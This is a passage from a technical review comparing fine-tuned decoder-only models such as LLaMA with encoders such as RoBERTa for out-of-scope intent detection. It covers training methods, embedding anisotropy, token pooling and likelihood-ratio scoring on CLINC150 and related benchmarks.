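Liu and colleagues varied the number of labelled training examples per intent on the banking and travel splits of CLINC150. They used the same number of validation examples, except in the last row of the table, where each intent has 100 training and 20 validation examples. The validation examples also serve as the reference points for the distances. The table gives in-scope accuracy, then AUROC and FPR95 for each distance.

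| Examples per class | Banking accuracy | Banking, cosine | Banking, Mahalanobis | Travel accuracy | Travel, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 0.905 / 51.0% | 0.500 / 100% | 52.6% | 0.910 / 48.1% | 0.500 / 100% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 0.962 / 25.5% | 0.863 / 61.4% | 96.4% | 0.974 / 14.8% | 0.897 / 64.4% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 0.968 / 15.7% | 0.937 / 42.4% | 98.4% | 0.982 / 7.8% | 0.975 / 13.7% |
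| 100 | 97.3% | 0.964 / 14.7% | 0.958 / 23.1% | 99.1% | 0.978 / 4.9% | 0.980 / 4.5% |

Five examples per class give most of the gain in cosine AUROC. Beyond ten examples, AUROC stops rising and only FPR95 still improves, from 7.8% to 4.9% in the travel domain. Mahalanobis distance needs far more data, and with one example per class it does no better than chance.

Fine-tuning on even one example per intent helps a little. The frozen LLaMA-7B had cosine AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.887 with 20 reference examples per intent. After training on one example per intent, it reached 0.905 and 0.910 with only one reference example per intent. It still assigned barely more than half of the in-scope requests to the right intent, so with this little training it is better at detecting whether a request is in scope than at identifying its intent.

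Fine-tuned on all the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model has slightly higher cosine AUROCs than the frozen 65-billion one, at 0.964 against 0.956 in banking and 0.978 against 0.976 in travel. These differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.01 for an AUROC near 0.96 on test sets of this size. Matching the larger model is still useful to a developer, because the smaller one needs about a ninth of the memory. Fine-tuning requires labelled requests, but 10 training and 10 validation examples for each of seven or eight intents come to only 140 to 160.

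Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned results cover only models of about 7 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them whether a fine-tuned 65B model would pull ahead again. Even models of this size differ noticeably after fine-tuning, with cosine AUROCs on the full banking data of 0.932 for OPT-6.7B, 0.964 for LLaMA-7B and 0.970 for LLaMA-2-7B.

Fine-tuning does little to improve far-shift detection. With all the training data, LLaMA-7B's cosine AUROC rises from 0.990 frozen to 0.993 on SST-2 but falls from 0.998 to 0.993 on 20 Newsgroups. Training on one SST-2 example per class lowers AUROC to 0.954 and raises the share of out-of-scope texts accepted from 0.6% to 25%. Part of that loss must come from the reference set, which then contains only two sentences.

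### A classification layer on the same split

The comparison of training methods on SST-2 provides little evidence about near shift. A later paper by largely the same team, *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), tests near shift using LLaMA-7B and the same banking and travel data. It compares generative training, a classification layer, and the team's own method, which matches requests to class names.

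Their method gives each class a *prototype*, a vector that stands for the class. To compute it, they put a few trainable vectors in front of the class name, start those vectors from the words "banking intent of" or "travel intent of", and take LLaMA's embedding of the last token. Training with LoRA then moves the embedding $h$ of each request towards the prototype $p_j$ of its own class and away from the others:

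$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h, p_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, p_k)/\tau}}$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.01, which makes the loss very sensitive to small differences. If one prototype's cosine with the request is 0.05 higher than another's, its term in the sum is about 150 times as large. An additional loss keeps the prototypes apart by penalising the squared cosine between every pair of them, with a weight of 0.2:

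$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(p_j, p_k)^2$$

Detection uses the cosine distance to the nearest validation example, as before. The cells again give AUROC and FPR95.

| Examples per class | Training method | Banking accuracy | Banking, cosine | Travel accuracy | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Generative | 88.2% | 0.962 / 25.5% | 96.4% | 0.974 / 14.8% |
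| 5 | Classification layer | 91.9% | 0.924 / 39.0% | 98.1% | 0.967 / 17.6% |
| 5 | Prototypes | 96.4% | 0.970 / 21.5% | 99.0% | 0.981 / 10.3% |
| 100 | Generative | 97.3% | 0.964 / 14.7% | 99.1% | 0.978 / 4.9% |
| 100 | Classification layer | 98.8% | 0.964 / 19.7% | 99.6% | 0.996 / 1.3% |
| 100 | Prototypes | 98.3% | 0.971 / 14.1% | 99.7% | 0.994 / 0.6% |

With five examples per class, the classification layer detects hidden intents less well than generative training, in line with the SST-2 result. With all the data, the two tie on AUROC in banking, and the classification layer is clearly better in travel. So generative training seems to have an advantage on near shift only when there are few examples. One possible explanation is that a model trained to write "bill balance" learns something from the words in the class name, whereas a classification layer gets only a class number and has to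 infer the meaning of the class from examples. With a hundred examples, the name matters less.

The training runs also differ in length and model selection, though. The generative results come from the earlier paper, where models were trained for up to 50 epochs and selected by in-scope performance. For the other two methods, the team trained for 25 epochs and kept the model with the lowest validation loss.

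Prototypes do at least as well as either alternative in almost every comparison, and their lead is largest with five examples. Much of that lead depends on the diversity loss. Without it, prototypes in banking with five examples are more accurate than generative training (94.3% against 88.2%) but worse at detecting out-of-scope text, with an AUROC of 0.950 and an FPR95 of 32.4%.

Unfortunately, the channel-prototype paper includes no encoder, although its method does not require a decoder-only model. RoBERTa can embed both class names and requests, so training it with the same two losses would give it the information in the names, which an ordinary classification layer leaves out.

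### LLaMA-7B against RoBERTa-large

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of model on near shift covers only the banking split. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all the labelled data for the known banking intents and computed the same four scores. The table gives AUROC and includes the two other decoder-only models of similar size.

| Model, fine-tuned on banking | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Softmax | Energy |
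|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.670 | 0.717 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.944 | 0.937 |

Even with the better distance for each model, RoBERTa-large trails LLaMA-7B by 0.14. In an example from Liu and colleagues, RoBERTa assigned most requests with the hidden intent "bill balance" to the known intent "bank balance". LLaMA got most of these requests right, but it also failed on "what is the balance on my bills". They again blame anisotropy.

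The direction of the result is believable, since near shift should cause this kind of confusion in a small model. Its size is harder to accept, because RoBERTa's softmax AUROC of 0.670 is poor for a model trained on a hundred labelled examples for each of seven or eight intents. The comparison lists only AUROC, and in-scope accuracy would be needed to tell whether RoBERTa had learned the known intents at all.

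The comparison therefore depends heavily on how the team trained the encoder. The learning rate they chose for LLaMA, $10^{-4}$, suits the small matrices that LoRA adds. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used $10^{-5}$ to fine-tune all of RoBERTa-large in *Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*. If the team trained RoBERTa-large with LLaMA's settings in the banking test, the encoder may well have been badly trained, which would explain part of the 0.14 gap. Training it again with a suitable learning rate and reporting its accuracy would easily settle the question.

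### Size among fine-tuned decoder-only models

Evidence from smaller models adds to the doubt. In *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) tested six decoder-only models, from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion). In their easier test, which they call "far", they trained the models on all 150 intents of CLINC150 and tested them with the dataset's own out-of-scope queries. In their harder test, they held out some of the Banking77 intents, which is near shift in the strict sense.

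The comparison covers several training methods. One trains only a classification layer on top of a frozen model, and another fine-tunes every weight. Others, including LoRA, train a number of weights equal to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the model's parameters. The table gives the AUROC for detecting out-of-scope text with the energy score.

| Test | Training | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | GPT-J |
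|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Classification layer only | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| CLINC150 | All weights | 0.968 | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.984 |
| CLINC150 | LoRA, 0.1% | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Banking77 | Classification layer only | 0.730 | 0.752 | 0.805 | 0.776 | 0.866 | 0.891 |
| Banking77 | All weights | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
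| Banking77 | LoRA, 0.1% | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that increasing model size improves far detection steadily and near detection only trivially. Their results only partly support this. When they train all weights, going from the smallest model to the largest adds 0.016 on CLINC150, the far test, and 0.037 on Banking77, the near test. The far test gains more only in relative terms, with the distance to a perfect score falling by half on CLINC150 and by 37% on Banking77.

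After fine-tuning, the first few hundred million parameters seem to improve near-shift detection more than the billions after them. With LoRA, GPT-2 large (about 774 million parameters) scores within 0.011 of GPT-J, which is nearly eight times as large. RoBERTa-large, at 355 million, is at the lower end of the range where size still makes a clear difference.

Training all the weights of the smallest GPT-2 gives an energy AUROC of 0.901 on Banking77. Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, which is three times the size, has 0.717 on the CLINC150 banking split. The figures are not directly comparable because the datasets and hidden intents differ, but Banking77 is unlikely to be the easier dataset, since its 77 intents all come from one domain.

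The two papers also report conflicting results for small fine-tuned encoders. Cho and colleagues found that frozen models of every size up to GPT-J did far worse than a fine-tuned BERT-base scored with Mahalanobis distance. In Liu and colleagues' tests, also with Mahalanobis distance, the frozen LLaMA-7B beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on banking, 0.896 to 0.821. LLaMA is newer than GPT-J, which may explain some of the reversal. A weakly trained RoBERTa would also explain it.

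They disagree about scores as well. Cho and colleagues find that energy works best for fine-tuned decoder-only models, while Liu and colleagues find that cosine distance does, so neither score is best in general. On Banking77, GPT-2 small has an AUROC of 0.913 with energy and 0.731 with cosine distance. Cho and colleagues suspect that the last token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next token, is a poor summary of a text. But from GPT-2 large upwards the gap nearly closes (0.951 against 0.948 for GPT-J), so the explanation fits only the two smallest models. The form of training probably matters too. Cho and colleagues train a classification layer, which gives every class its own logit, while Liu and colleagues have to use the logit of the first token in each class name.

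Cho and colleagues seem to have mislabelled some of their results. They present the comparison of scores as LoRA results, but on CLINC150 the energy figures for all four GPT-2 models equal those they list elsewhere for adapters, another method that trains a small number of added weights. The pattern across model sizes is the same whichever label is right.

### How much encoder systems differ from one another

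An encoder's detection score depends heavily on the method that uses it. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a dozen earlier methods, all built on BERT-base, with 25, 50 or 75% of the intents treated as known. The table gives F1 for the out-of-scope class on Banking77, in per cent.

| Method | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 39.4 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
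| Extra class trained on artificial outliers | 82.7 | 72.6 | 59.9 |
| Adaptive decision boundary | 85.1 | 79.4 | 67.3 |
| Distance-aware adaptive boundary | 86.6 | 81.9 | 69.4 |
| DROID | 96.6 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

With the same encoder and 25% of intents known, F1 ranges from 39 to 87 across methods, excluding DROID. So a single fine-tuned RoBERTa with a post-hoc score can't represent what encoders achieve on near shift.

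The extra-class method, from *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021), adds a class for out-of-scope text and trains it on two kinds of invented outlier. "Easy" outliers are far from the known classes, and "hard" ones are close to them. The method makes a hard outlier by taking a weighted average of the embeddings of two requests from different known intents. This places the outlier between two classes, where near-shift requests are likely to fall, and requires no real out-of-scope data.

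DROID combines this idea with two frozen encoders. One is the Universal Sentence Encoder, which provides general-purpose embeddings. The other is first trained on unlabelled text from the domain to give a sentence and a damaged copy of it the same embedding. Small trainable layers, with about 1.56 million parameters in total, combine the two embeddings and choose between the known intents and the out-of-scope class. Each training epoch uses 500 averaged embeddings and 500 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as outliers. DROID also treats a request as out of scope if the highest class probability is below a threshold, which was 0.7 in the reported runs.

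DROID beats earlier methods by a large margin, but several features of the test favour it. Rashwan and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries, few of which concern banking, to the test set of every dataset, including Banking77. With 75% of Banking77's intents known, the 19 or so hidden intents contribute about 760 test queries, so roughly 60% of the out-of-scope texts come from CLINC150. A detector that rejects all of those and only 60% of the hidden intents' queries has a recall of 84%. If the earlier methods were tested on hidden banking intents alone, the easier test explains some of DROID's lead.

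Much of DROID's result also comes from the encoder trained on unlabelled text. On Banking77 with 25% of intents known, DROID reaches an F1 of 90.8 on the known intents when that encoder has trained on CLINC150 text, and 65.6 with a generic version. If the unlabelled text included queries from hidden intents or the out-of-scope set, the encoder would have seen test material, though without labels. The paper describes tuning the threshold on in-scope validation data only, but elsewhere describes a validation set that includes 221 out-of-domain questions. The softmax row for StackOverflow, a dataset of programming questions, is identical to the one for CLINC150, which looks like a copying error.

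Rashwan and colleagues argue that compact systems suit live assistants better than large language models, which are slow and expensive. DROID is evidence that encoder systems can improve a good deal, but Rashwan and colleagues did not test a decoder-only model, so their results don't show how encoder systems compare with LLaMA.

### Higher in-scope accuracy is a different result

Large models classify in-scope text somewhat better. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of several Llama models and compared them with RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups and on MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant requests sorted into 60 intents.

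| Fine-tuned model | 20 Newsgroups accuracy | MASSIVE intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.9% | 90.8% |

The Llama-2 and Llama-3-8B rows use a prompt without examples, and the 70B row uses one with five. On newsgroups, Llama-3-70B leads RoBERTa-large by 3.8 points, and Llama-3-8B already has nearly all of that lead. On intents, the usual material for out-of-scope detection, the lead is 0.7 points, or about 21 of the 2,974 test requests. The standard error of each accuracy is around half a point, so this lead could be partly due to chance. Zhao and colleagues explored RoBERTa's training settings only briefly, while the Llama models ran on eight 80 GB GPUs for up to three days.

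In-scope accuracy is measured only on texts that belong to one of the known classes. A more accurate classifier can be worse at detecting out-of-scope text, as the LLaMA-7B results on the banking split show. With five examples per class, the classification layer has higher accuracy than generative training (91.9% against 88.2%) but accepts more hidden-intent requests at the 95% threshold (39.0% against 25.5%). Accuracy depends on telling known classes apart, and a model can do that with features that don't indicate whether a request belongs to any of them.

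### What a fair match would hold equal

For a fair comparison, both kinds of model need the same information about the classes, not just the same number of labelled examples. Generative training and prototypes use the class names, while DROID uses unlabelled text and invented outliers. An encoder trained only on numeric class labels has none of this information, so a gap between it and LLaMA reflects both LLaMA's larger size and the extra information. Training RoBERTa-large with the prototype losses would remove that difference in information, as would giving LLaMA the same outliers as DROID.

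Tuning effort is the easiest factor to equalise between the two kinds of model. For each model, a researcher would try several learning rates and training lengths, select the best by in-scope validation performance, and report the in-scope accuracy with the detection scores. RoBERTa-large is small enough that a dozen such runs take less compute than one run with a large LLaMA.

The rule for choosing a score should be fixed in advance. Cosine distance suits LLaMA-7B after generative training, Mahalanobis distance suits Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa, and energy suits Cho and colleagues' small GPT-2 models, so using the same score for every model favours one kind. Picking each model's best score on the test data overstates how well both kinds perform. A researcher could choose the score for each model on the travel split and then report results on banking.

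Both models must also have the same intents hidden, and the choice of hidden intents should vary, because some random halves are harder than others. With a single domain, the standard error is about 0.01, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Testing all ten CLINC150 domains would cut the standard error of the average to roughly 0.003 and show whether an encoder's weakness in banking extends to other domains.

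## Whether the shape of the embedding space explains the gap

Bad training settings may explain why RoBERTa-large did so poorly on hidden banking intents, but Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the embeddings, which all point in almost the same direction for RoBERTa but not for LLaMA. If they are right, LLaMA's advantage need not come from encoding more information about banking, and a correction that takes little compute might remove much of RoBERTa's deficit.

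### The argument and its measurements

According to this argument, BERT-family models place the embeddings of all texts in a narrow cone. Any two texts then have a cosine similarity close to 1, so cosine distance separates them poorly. LLaMA's embeddings are much more spread out, so LLaMA can detect hidden intents that RoBERTa confuses with known ones. Liu and colleagues use the argument to explain both why cosine distance works so well with LLaMA and why RoBERTa mistook "bill balance" requests for "bank balance" ones.

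They adapted their measure of anisotropy from Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), which used random pairs of words. For $n$ texts with embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it is the average cosine over all pairs of different texts:

$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \left| \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(z_i, z_j) \right|$$

If the vectors point in all directions equally often, the space is *isotropic* and the value is close to 0. If they all point the same way, it is 1. Liu and colleagues measured the last layer of each model:

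| Queries | LLaMA-7B | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| All of CLINC150 | 0.473 | 0.9991 |
| Banking | 0.553 | 0.9992 |
| Travel | 0.531 | 0.9989 |

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.553 are 56 degrees apart, while two with a cosine of 0.9992 are about 2 degrees apart, so the difference between the models is very large. LLaMA's embeddings are still not isotropic, although Liu and colleagues call them that.

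Let $\bar{u}$ be the average of the embeddings after each is scaled to length one. For large $n$, the anisotropy equals $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$, and $1 - \lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2$ is the average squared distance of the scaled embeddings from their mean. On banking queries, this average is 0.447 for LLaMA and 0.0008 for RoBERTa, over 500 times smaller. Anisotropy therefore measures how much the texts' embeddings have in common, but not whether the remaining variation separates known intents from hidden ones.

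### A cone in two dimensions

Suppose a model gives a known request the embedding (100, 1) and a request with a hidden intent the embedding (100, −1). Their cosine is 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998, which is as extreme as any value in RoBERTa's column. But subtracting the common part, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

A detector may not need the subtraction. If another request with the known intent has the embedding (100, 0.5), its cosine distance from (100, 1) is about 0.0000125, compared with 0.0002 for the hidden request. Both distances are tiny, but the hidden request is 16 times as far away, and AUROC depends only on the order of the distances.

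Cosine distance can fail when the common part varies from text to text. Suppose a request with the known intent has the embedding (25, 1). Its second coordinate is the same as the reference's, but its cosine distance from the reference is 0.00045, so the detector gives it a higher suspicion score than the hidden request. Subtracting (100, 0) from all three vectors restores the right order.

Timkey and van Schijndel's *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split cosine similarity into the contributions of individual dimensions and found that, in real language models, a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens. Variation in those dimensions that is unrelated to intent would then mask differences in the others.

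Subtracting the average embedding is an easy remedy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) cites earlier work in which this step made language-model representations almost perfectly isotropic. Liu and colleagues do not report RoBERTa's cosine scores after this step. The test would take almost no computation, and if the cone is the cause, RoBERTa's AUROC should rise sharply.

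### Scores that the cone should not affect

The Mahalanobis score already provides much of this test. It subtracts a class mean from each embedding, which removes any part that all texts share. It also adjusts for stretching. If we replace every embedding $h$ by $h' = Ah + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ a fixed vector, the class means become $A\mu_j + b$ and the covariance becomes $A \Sigma A^\top$. The distance does not change:

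$$(h' - \mu'_j)^\top (A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (h' - \mu'_j) = (h - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_j)$$

As with LLaMA, the covariance matrix in the banking test has no inverse, and a pseudo-inverse does not preserve this equality for every $A$. But the vector $b$ still cancels out, and so does any uniform change of scale. A narrow cone by itself should therefore not harm the Mahalanobis score.

Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large nevertheless trails LLaMA-7B on the banking split, by 0.171 with cosine distance and 0.137 with Mahalanobis distance. About 80% of the gap remains with Mahalanobis distance, which removes the shared component. The gap is largest with the softmax score, at 0.266, although that score does not use cosines. A shared component adds a constant to each class's logit, and a classification layer can learn to offset it.

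The far-shift results are mixed. On 20 Newsgroups, frozen RoBERTa-large does as well with cosine distance as with Mahalanobis distance, so a model with a narrow cone can still separate texts by angle. On SST-2 it does clearly worse with cosine distance, as the explanation predicts, but fine-tuning nearly removes the difference. Liu and colleagues quote AUROCs for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large of 0.962 with cosine distance and 0.969 with Mahalanobis distance.

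The RoBERTa model that confused bill and bank balances in the banking comparison was also fine-tuned, while the anisotropy values appear to come from frozen models. Fine-tuning changes the geometry of the embedding space, so the 0.999 value may not describe the model whose errors it is supposed to explain.

Liu and colleagues also measured the anisotropy of only one LLaMA model. The explanation would be more convincing if the 65-billion-parameter model, whose frozen embeddings do far better on near shift, were also more isotropic than the smaller ones. On this evidence, anisotropy plausibly explains some of RoBERTa's weakness with cosine distance, but not most of the near-shift gap.

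### Anisotropy in other models

Embeddings can occupy a narrow cone in decoders as well as encoders. Ethayarajh found this in GPT-2, a decoder-only model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) covers BERT and Mamba, a non-transformer model that predicts the next token. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) covers SBERT, an encoder trained to place similar sentences close together.

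| Model | Kind | Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 2 to 8 | decoder-only | words | about 0.6 |
| GPT-2, last layer | decoder-only | words | almost 1 |
| BERT | encoder | averages of token vectors | about 0.99 |
| Mamba-130M | next-token predictor, not a transformer | internal states | 0.9999 |
| SBERT | encoder | invoice texts | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The figures come from different texts and kinds of vector, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the embeddings of SBERT, a small encoder, spread out at least as much as LLaMA-7B's, and those from GPT-2's last layer spread out about as little as RoBERTa's. Godey and colleagues also found high average cosines in models of speech and images, and in models that read text character by character. They argue that self-attention, which encoders and decoder-only models share, itself produces anisotropy. In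 an experiment on an untrained transformer layer, adding the same vector to every input made the layer concentrate its attention on fewer tokens. They suggest that training favours such sharp attention and so pushes the vectors in a common direction.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, measured Llama models directly, using randomly chosen words, and found that neither BERT nor Llama produces isotropic representations. When they let a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model use the words to the right as well as the left, its average cosine rose in every layer. (They state the opposite in their conclusion, but report the increase in both their introduction and their analysis.) Adding unsupervised contrastive training lowered the average cosine, while supervised contrastive training gave the highest values. The models with supervised contrastive training generally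 did best on their tests of word meaning, in which a small classifier uses the embeddings.

Results for anomaly detection are similar. In the tests by Xiao and Fan, LLaMA-2 with supervised contrastive training did about as well as the unsupervised version or better, although the word measurements suggest it is the most anisotropic. Training on masked prediction alone also raises the average cosine, but that version did much worse on most tests. High anisotropy therefore occurs with both good and bad detection.

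Spreading embeddings out more evenly, which raises their isotropy, can reduce accuracy. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, gave multiple-choice questions to five decoder-only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and examined the last token's vector at each layer. In the middle-to-late layers of every model, isotropy dropped suddenly as the vectors formed one cluster per answer. In Qwen3-8B, answers read directly from the vector were right 33% of the time before the drop and 96% after it. Artificially raising isotropy at that point broke up the clusters and lowered accuracy.

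However, Coskun and colleagues measure isotropy by how evenly the variance spreads over the dimensions after subtracting the mean, not by the average cosine. For example, the four points (101, 1), (101, −1), (99, 1) and (99, −1) are perfectly isotropic by this measure, but the average cosine of their pairs is above 0.999. Their results thus don't contradict Liu and colleagues' measurements, but they do show that a classifier may need its embeddings to vary mainly along the few directions that distinguish its classes. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that some earlier conclusions about anisotropy depend on fragile metrics, and that isotropy is not always compatible with clustered embeddings.

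In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) tested several methods for making transformer embeddings more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. This suggests that the cone is not a general obstacle. Correcting it is therefore less likely to help RoBERTa much, but this would still need to be tested on out-of-scope queries.

### More pretraining text, or the benchmark itself

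LLaMA's training data contained far more text than RoBERTa's, so it may have included more about bills, balances and transfers. None of the comparisons changes the kind of model while keeping the amount of text fixed. Within the LLaMA family, though, the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Meta trained the 30- and 65-billion-parameter models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, yet the larger one, when frozen, is much better on the banking split.

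That text may have included the test queries. CLINC150 became public in September 2019, shortly after RoBERTa's release and more than three years before LLaMA's, so it could be in LLaMA's pretraining data but is almost certainly not in RoBERTa's. 20 Newsgroups and SST-2 are older than both models and could be in either's pretraining data.

How much exposure would help depends on whether the training data included the labels. Queries without labels would make known and hidden intents equally familiar, which gives a distance score no obvious advantage. A file that lists each query next to its intent could teach the model that "bill balance" and "balance" are separate categories, which is the distinction the banking split tests. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training text, so exposure could explain some of the improvement with size. Testing on new queries for the same intents,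 written after LLaMA's training data was collected, would show how much of its lead remains.

### Which token and layer supply the embedding

Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA's last token with the marker at the start of RoBERTa's input. RoBERTa's pretraining gives that marker no task of its own, so before fine-tuning it has had little training to summarise the text. Comparing only last layers may also make some models look more anisotropic than they are in most of their layers. Feng and colleagues found that BERT's average cosine similarity rises from the early layers to the late ones and peaks at the last, and Ethayarajh's GPT-2 figures follow the same pattern.

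*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and compares the usual sentence embedding, the last layer's classification token, with an average over layers and tokens. With SST-2 film reviews as the in-scope data, the average separates them more sharply from newsgroup posts. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, and it covers only a far shift, where the out-of-scope text is very different from the in-scope text. Still, it suggests that the usual embedding understates how well encoders can detect out-of-scope text.

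Averaging a text's token embeddings can remove the information that separates in-scope from out-of-scope text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens. Every in-scope text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every out-of-scope text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups, although the individual tokens separate them perfectly.

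Their method learns several vectors $w$ from in-scope text. For each one, it averages the token vectors with weights that are larger for tokens pointing in the direction of $w$:

$$\bar{z} = Z \, \text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w)$$

The columns of $Z$ are the token vectors, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\beta = 0$ and as many vectors $w$ as dimensions, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance on plain averages. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on PEGASUS, a summarisation model with both an encoder and a decoder, trained on BBC news. The table gives FPR95 for embeddings from the encoder. Deep SVDD, another learned detector, fits a sphere around in-scope text.

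| Method | CNN/Daily Mail news | Newsroom news | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, averaged tokens | 92% | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Deep SVDD | 74% | 36% | 0% | 1% |
| AP-OOD | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Plain averages already work on Reddit posts and chat dialogues, so almost all the improvement comes on news from other publishers, which is much closer to the training data. The news test involves a background shift, not hidden classes, and the gain was much smaller in translation, where FPR95 fell only from 77% to 70%. The result is still relevant to "what is the balance on my bills", where a single word decides whether the request is in scope and an average over seven words can easily hide its effect. Combining the token vectors differently might therefore help RoBERTa on near shift without adding parameters to the encoder.

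## Likelihood ratios from generative models

Besides embeddings for distance scores, a decoder-only model directly provides the probability of a text, which an encoder does not. A model that has learned to predict the next word in in-scope texts should give out-of-scope texts a low probability, and this training requires no intent labels.

### Why a text's probability is a poor score

The probability that the model gives a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, called the text's *likelihood*, is the product of its next-token predictions:

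$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A text's likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so it falls with each additional token, whatever the text is about. Suppose we fine-tune a model on newsgroup posts and give it an ordinary post of 300 tokens and a one-sentence film review of 10 tokens (the numbers are invented). The model predicts the post well, with an average log-probability of −2 per token, and the review badly, with −5 per token. The post's log-likelihood is −600 and the review's is −50. The out-of-scope review is $e^{550}$ times as probable as the in-scope post, so a detector that rejects improbable texts is more likely to reject the post than the review.

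This happens with real data too. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used 20 Newsgroups as the in-scope data and SST-2 film reviews as the out-of-scope data. The likelihood from Llama-2-7B gave an AUROC of 0.008, so a random review was less probable than a random post in fewer than one pair in a hundred. They attribute this to the much greater length of the newsgroup posts. With the long film reviews of IMDB as the out-of-scope data, the AUROC was 0.755.

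Reversing the likelihood score on SST-2 would give an AUROC of 0.992, so a rule that rejects short texts would probably do very well on this test. That makes the test a poor measure of whether a detector can identify what a text is about.

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens is the simplest correction. In the example it gives −2 for the post and −5 for the review, which ranks them correctly. In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) found correlations of −0.57 to −0.83 between a text's length and its likelihood on four datasets, and dividing by length removed most of the dependence. But some texts are easier to predict than others for reasons unrelated to scope. A post full of part numbers has a low probability per token even in the newsgroup where it belongs, while a bland sentence on any subject has a high one.

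### Deriving the ratio

The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best possible score for a text $x$ is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x) / p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the distributions of in-scope and out-of-scope texts. A detector that rejects a set of texts $R$ has a recall of $\sum_{x \in R} p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and a false rejection rate of $\sum_{x \in R} p_{\text{in}}(x)$. We want the highest recall for a fixed false rejection rate, say 5%. Rejecting a text adds $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to recall and $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the false rejection rate, so we should reject the texts with the largest ratio first.

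To prove this, let $R^*$ contain every text with $p_{\text{out}}(x) > \lambda\, p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $\lambda$ is the positive threshold that uses the whole allowance. Let $R$ be any other set within the allowance. The difference $p_{\text{out}}(x) - \lambda\, p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is positive for every text in $R^*$ and zero or negative for every text outside it, so its sum over $R^*$ is at least as large as its sum over $R$. Rearranging gives

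$$\text{recall}(R^*) - \text{recall}(R) \;\ge\; \lambda \left[\text{false rejections}(R^*) - \text{false rejections}(R)\right] \;\ge\; 0$$

Since this holds for every allowance, no other score can have a higher AUROC.

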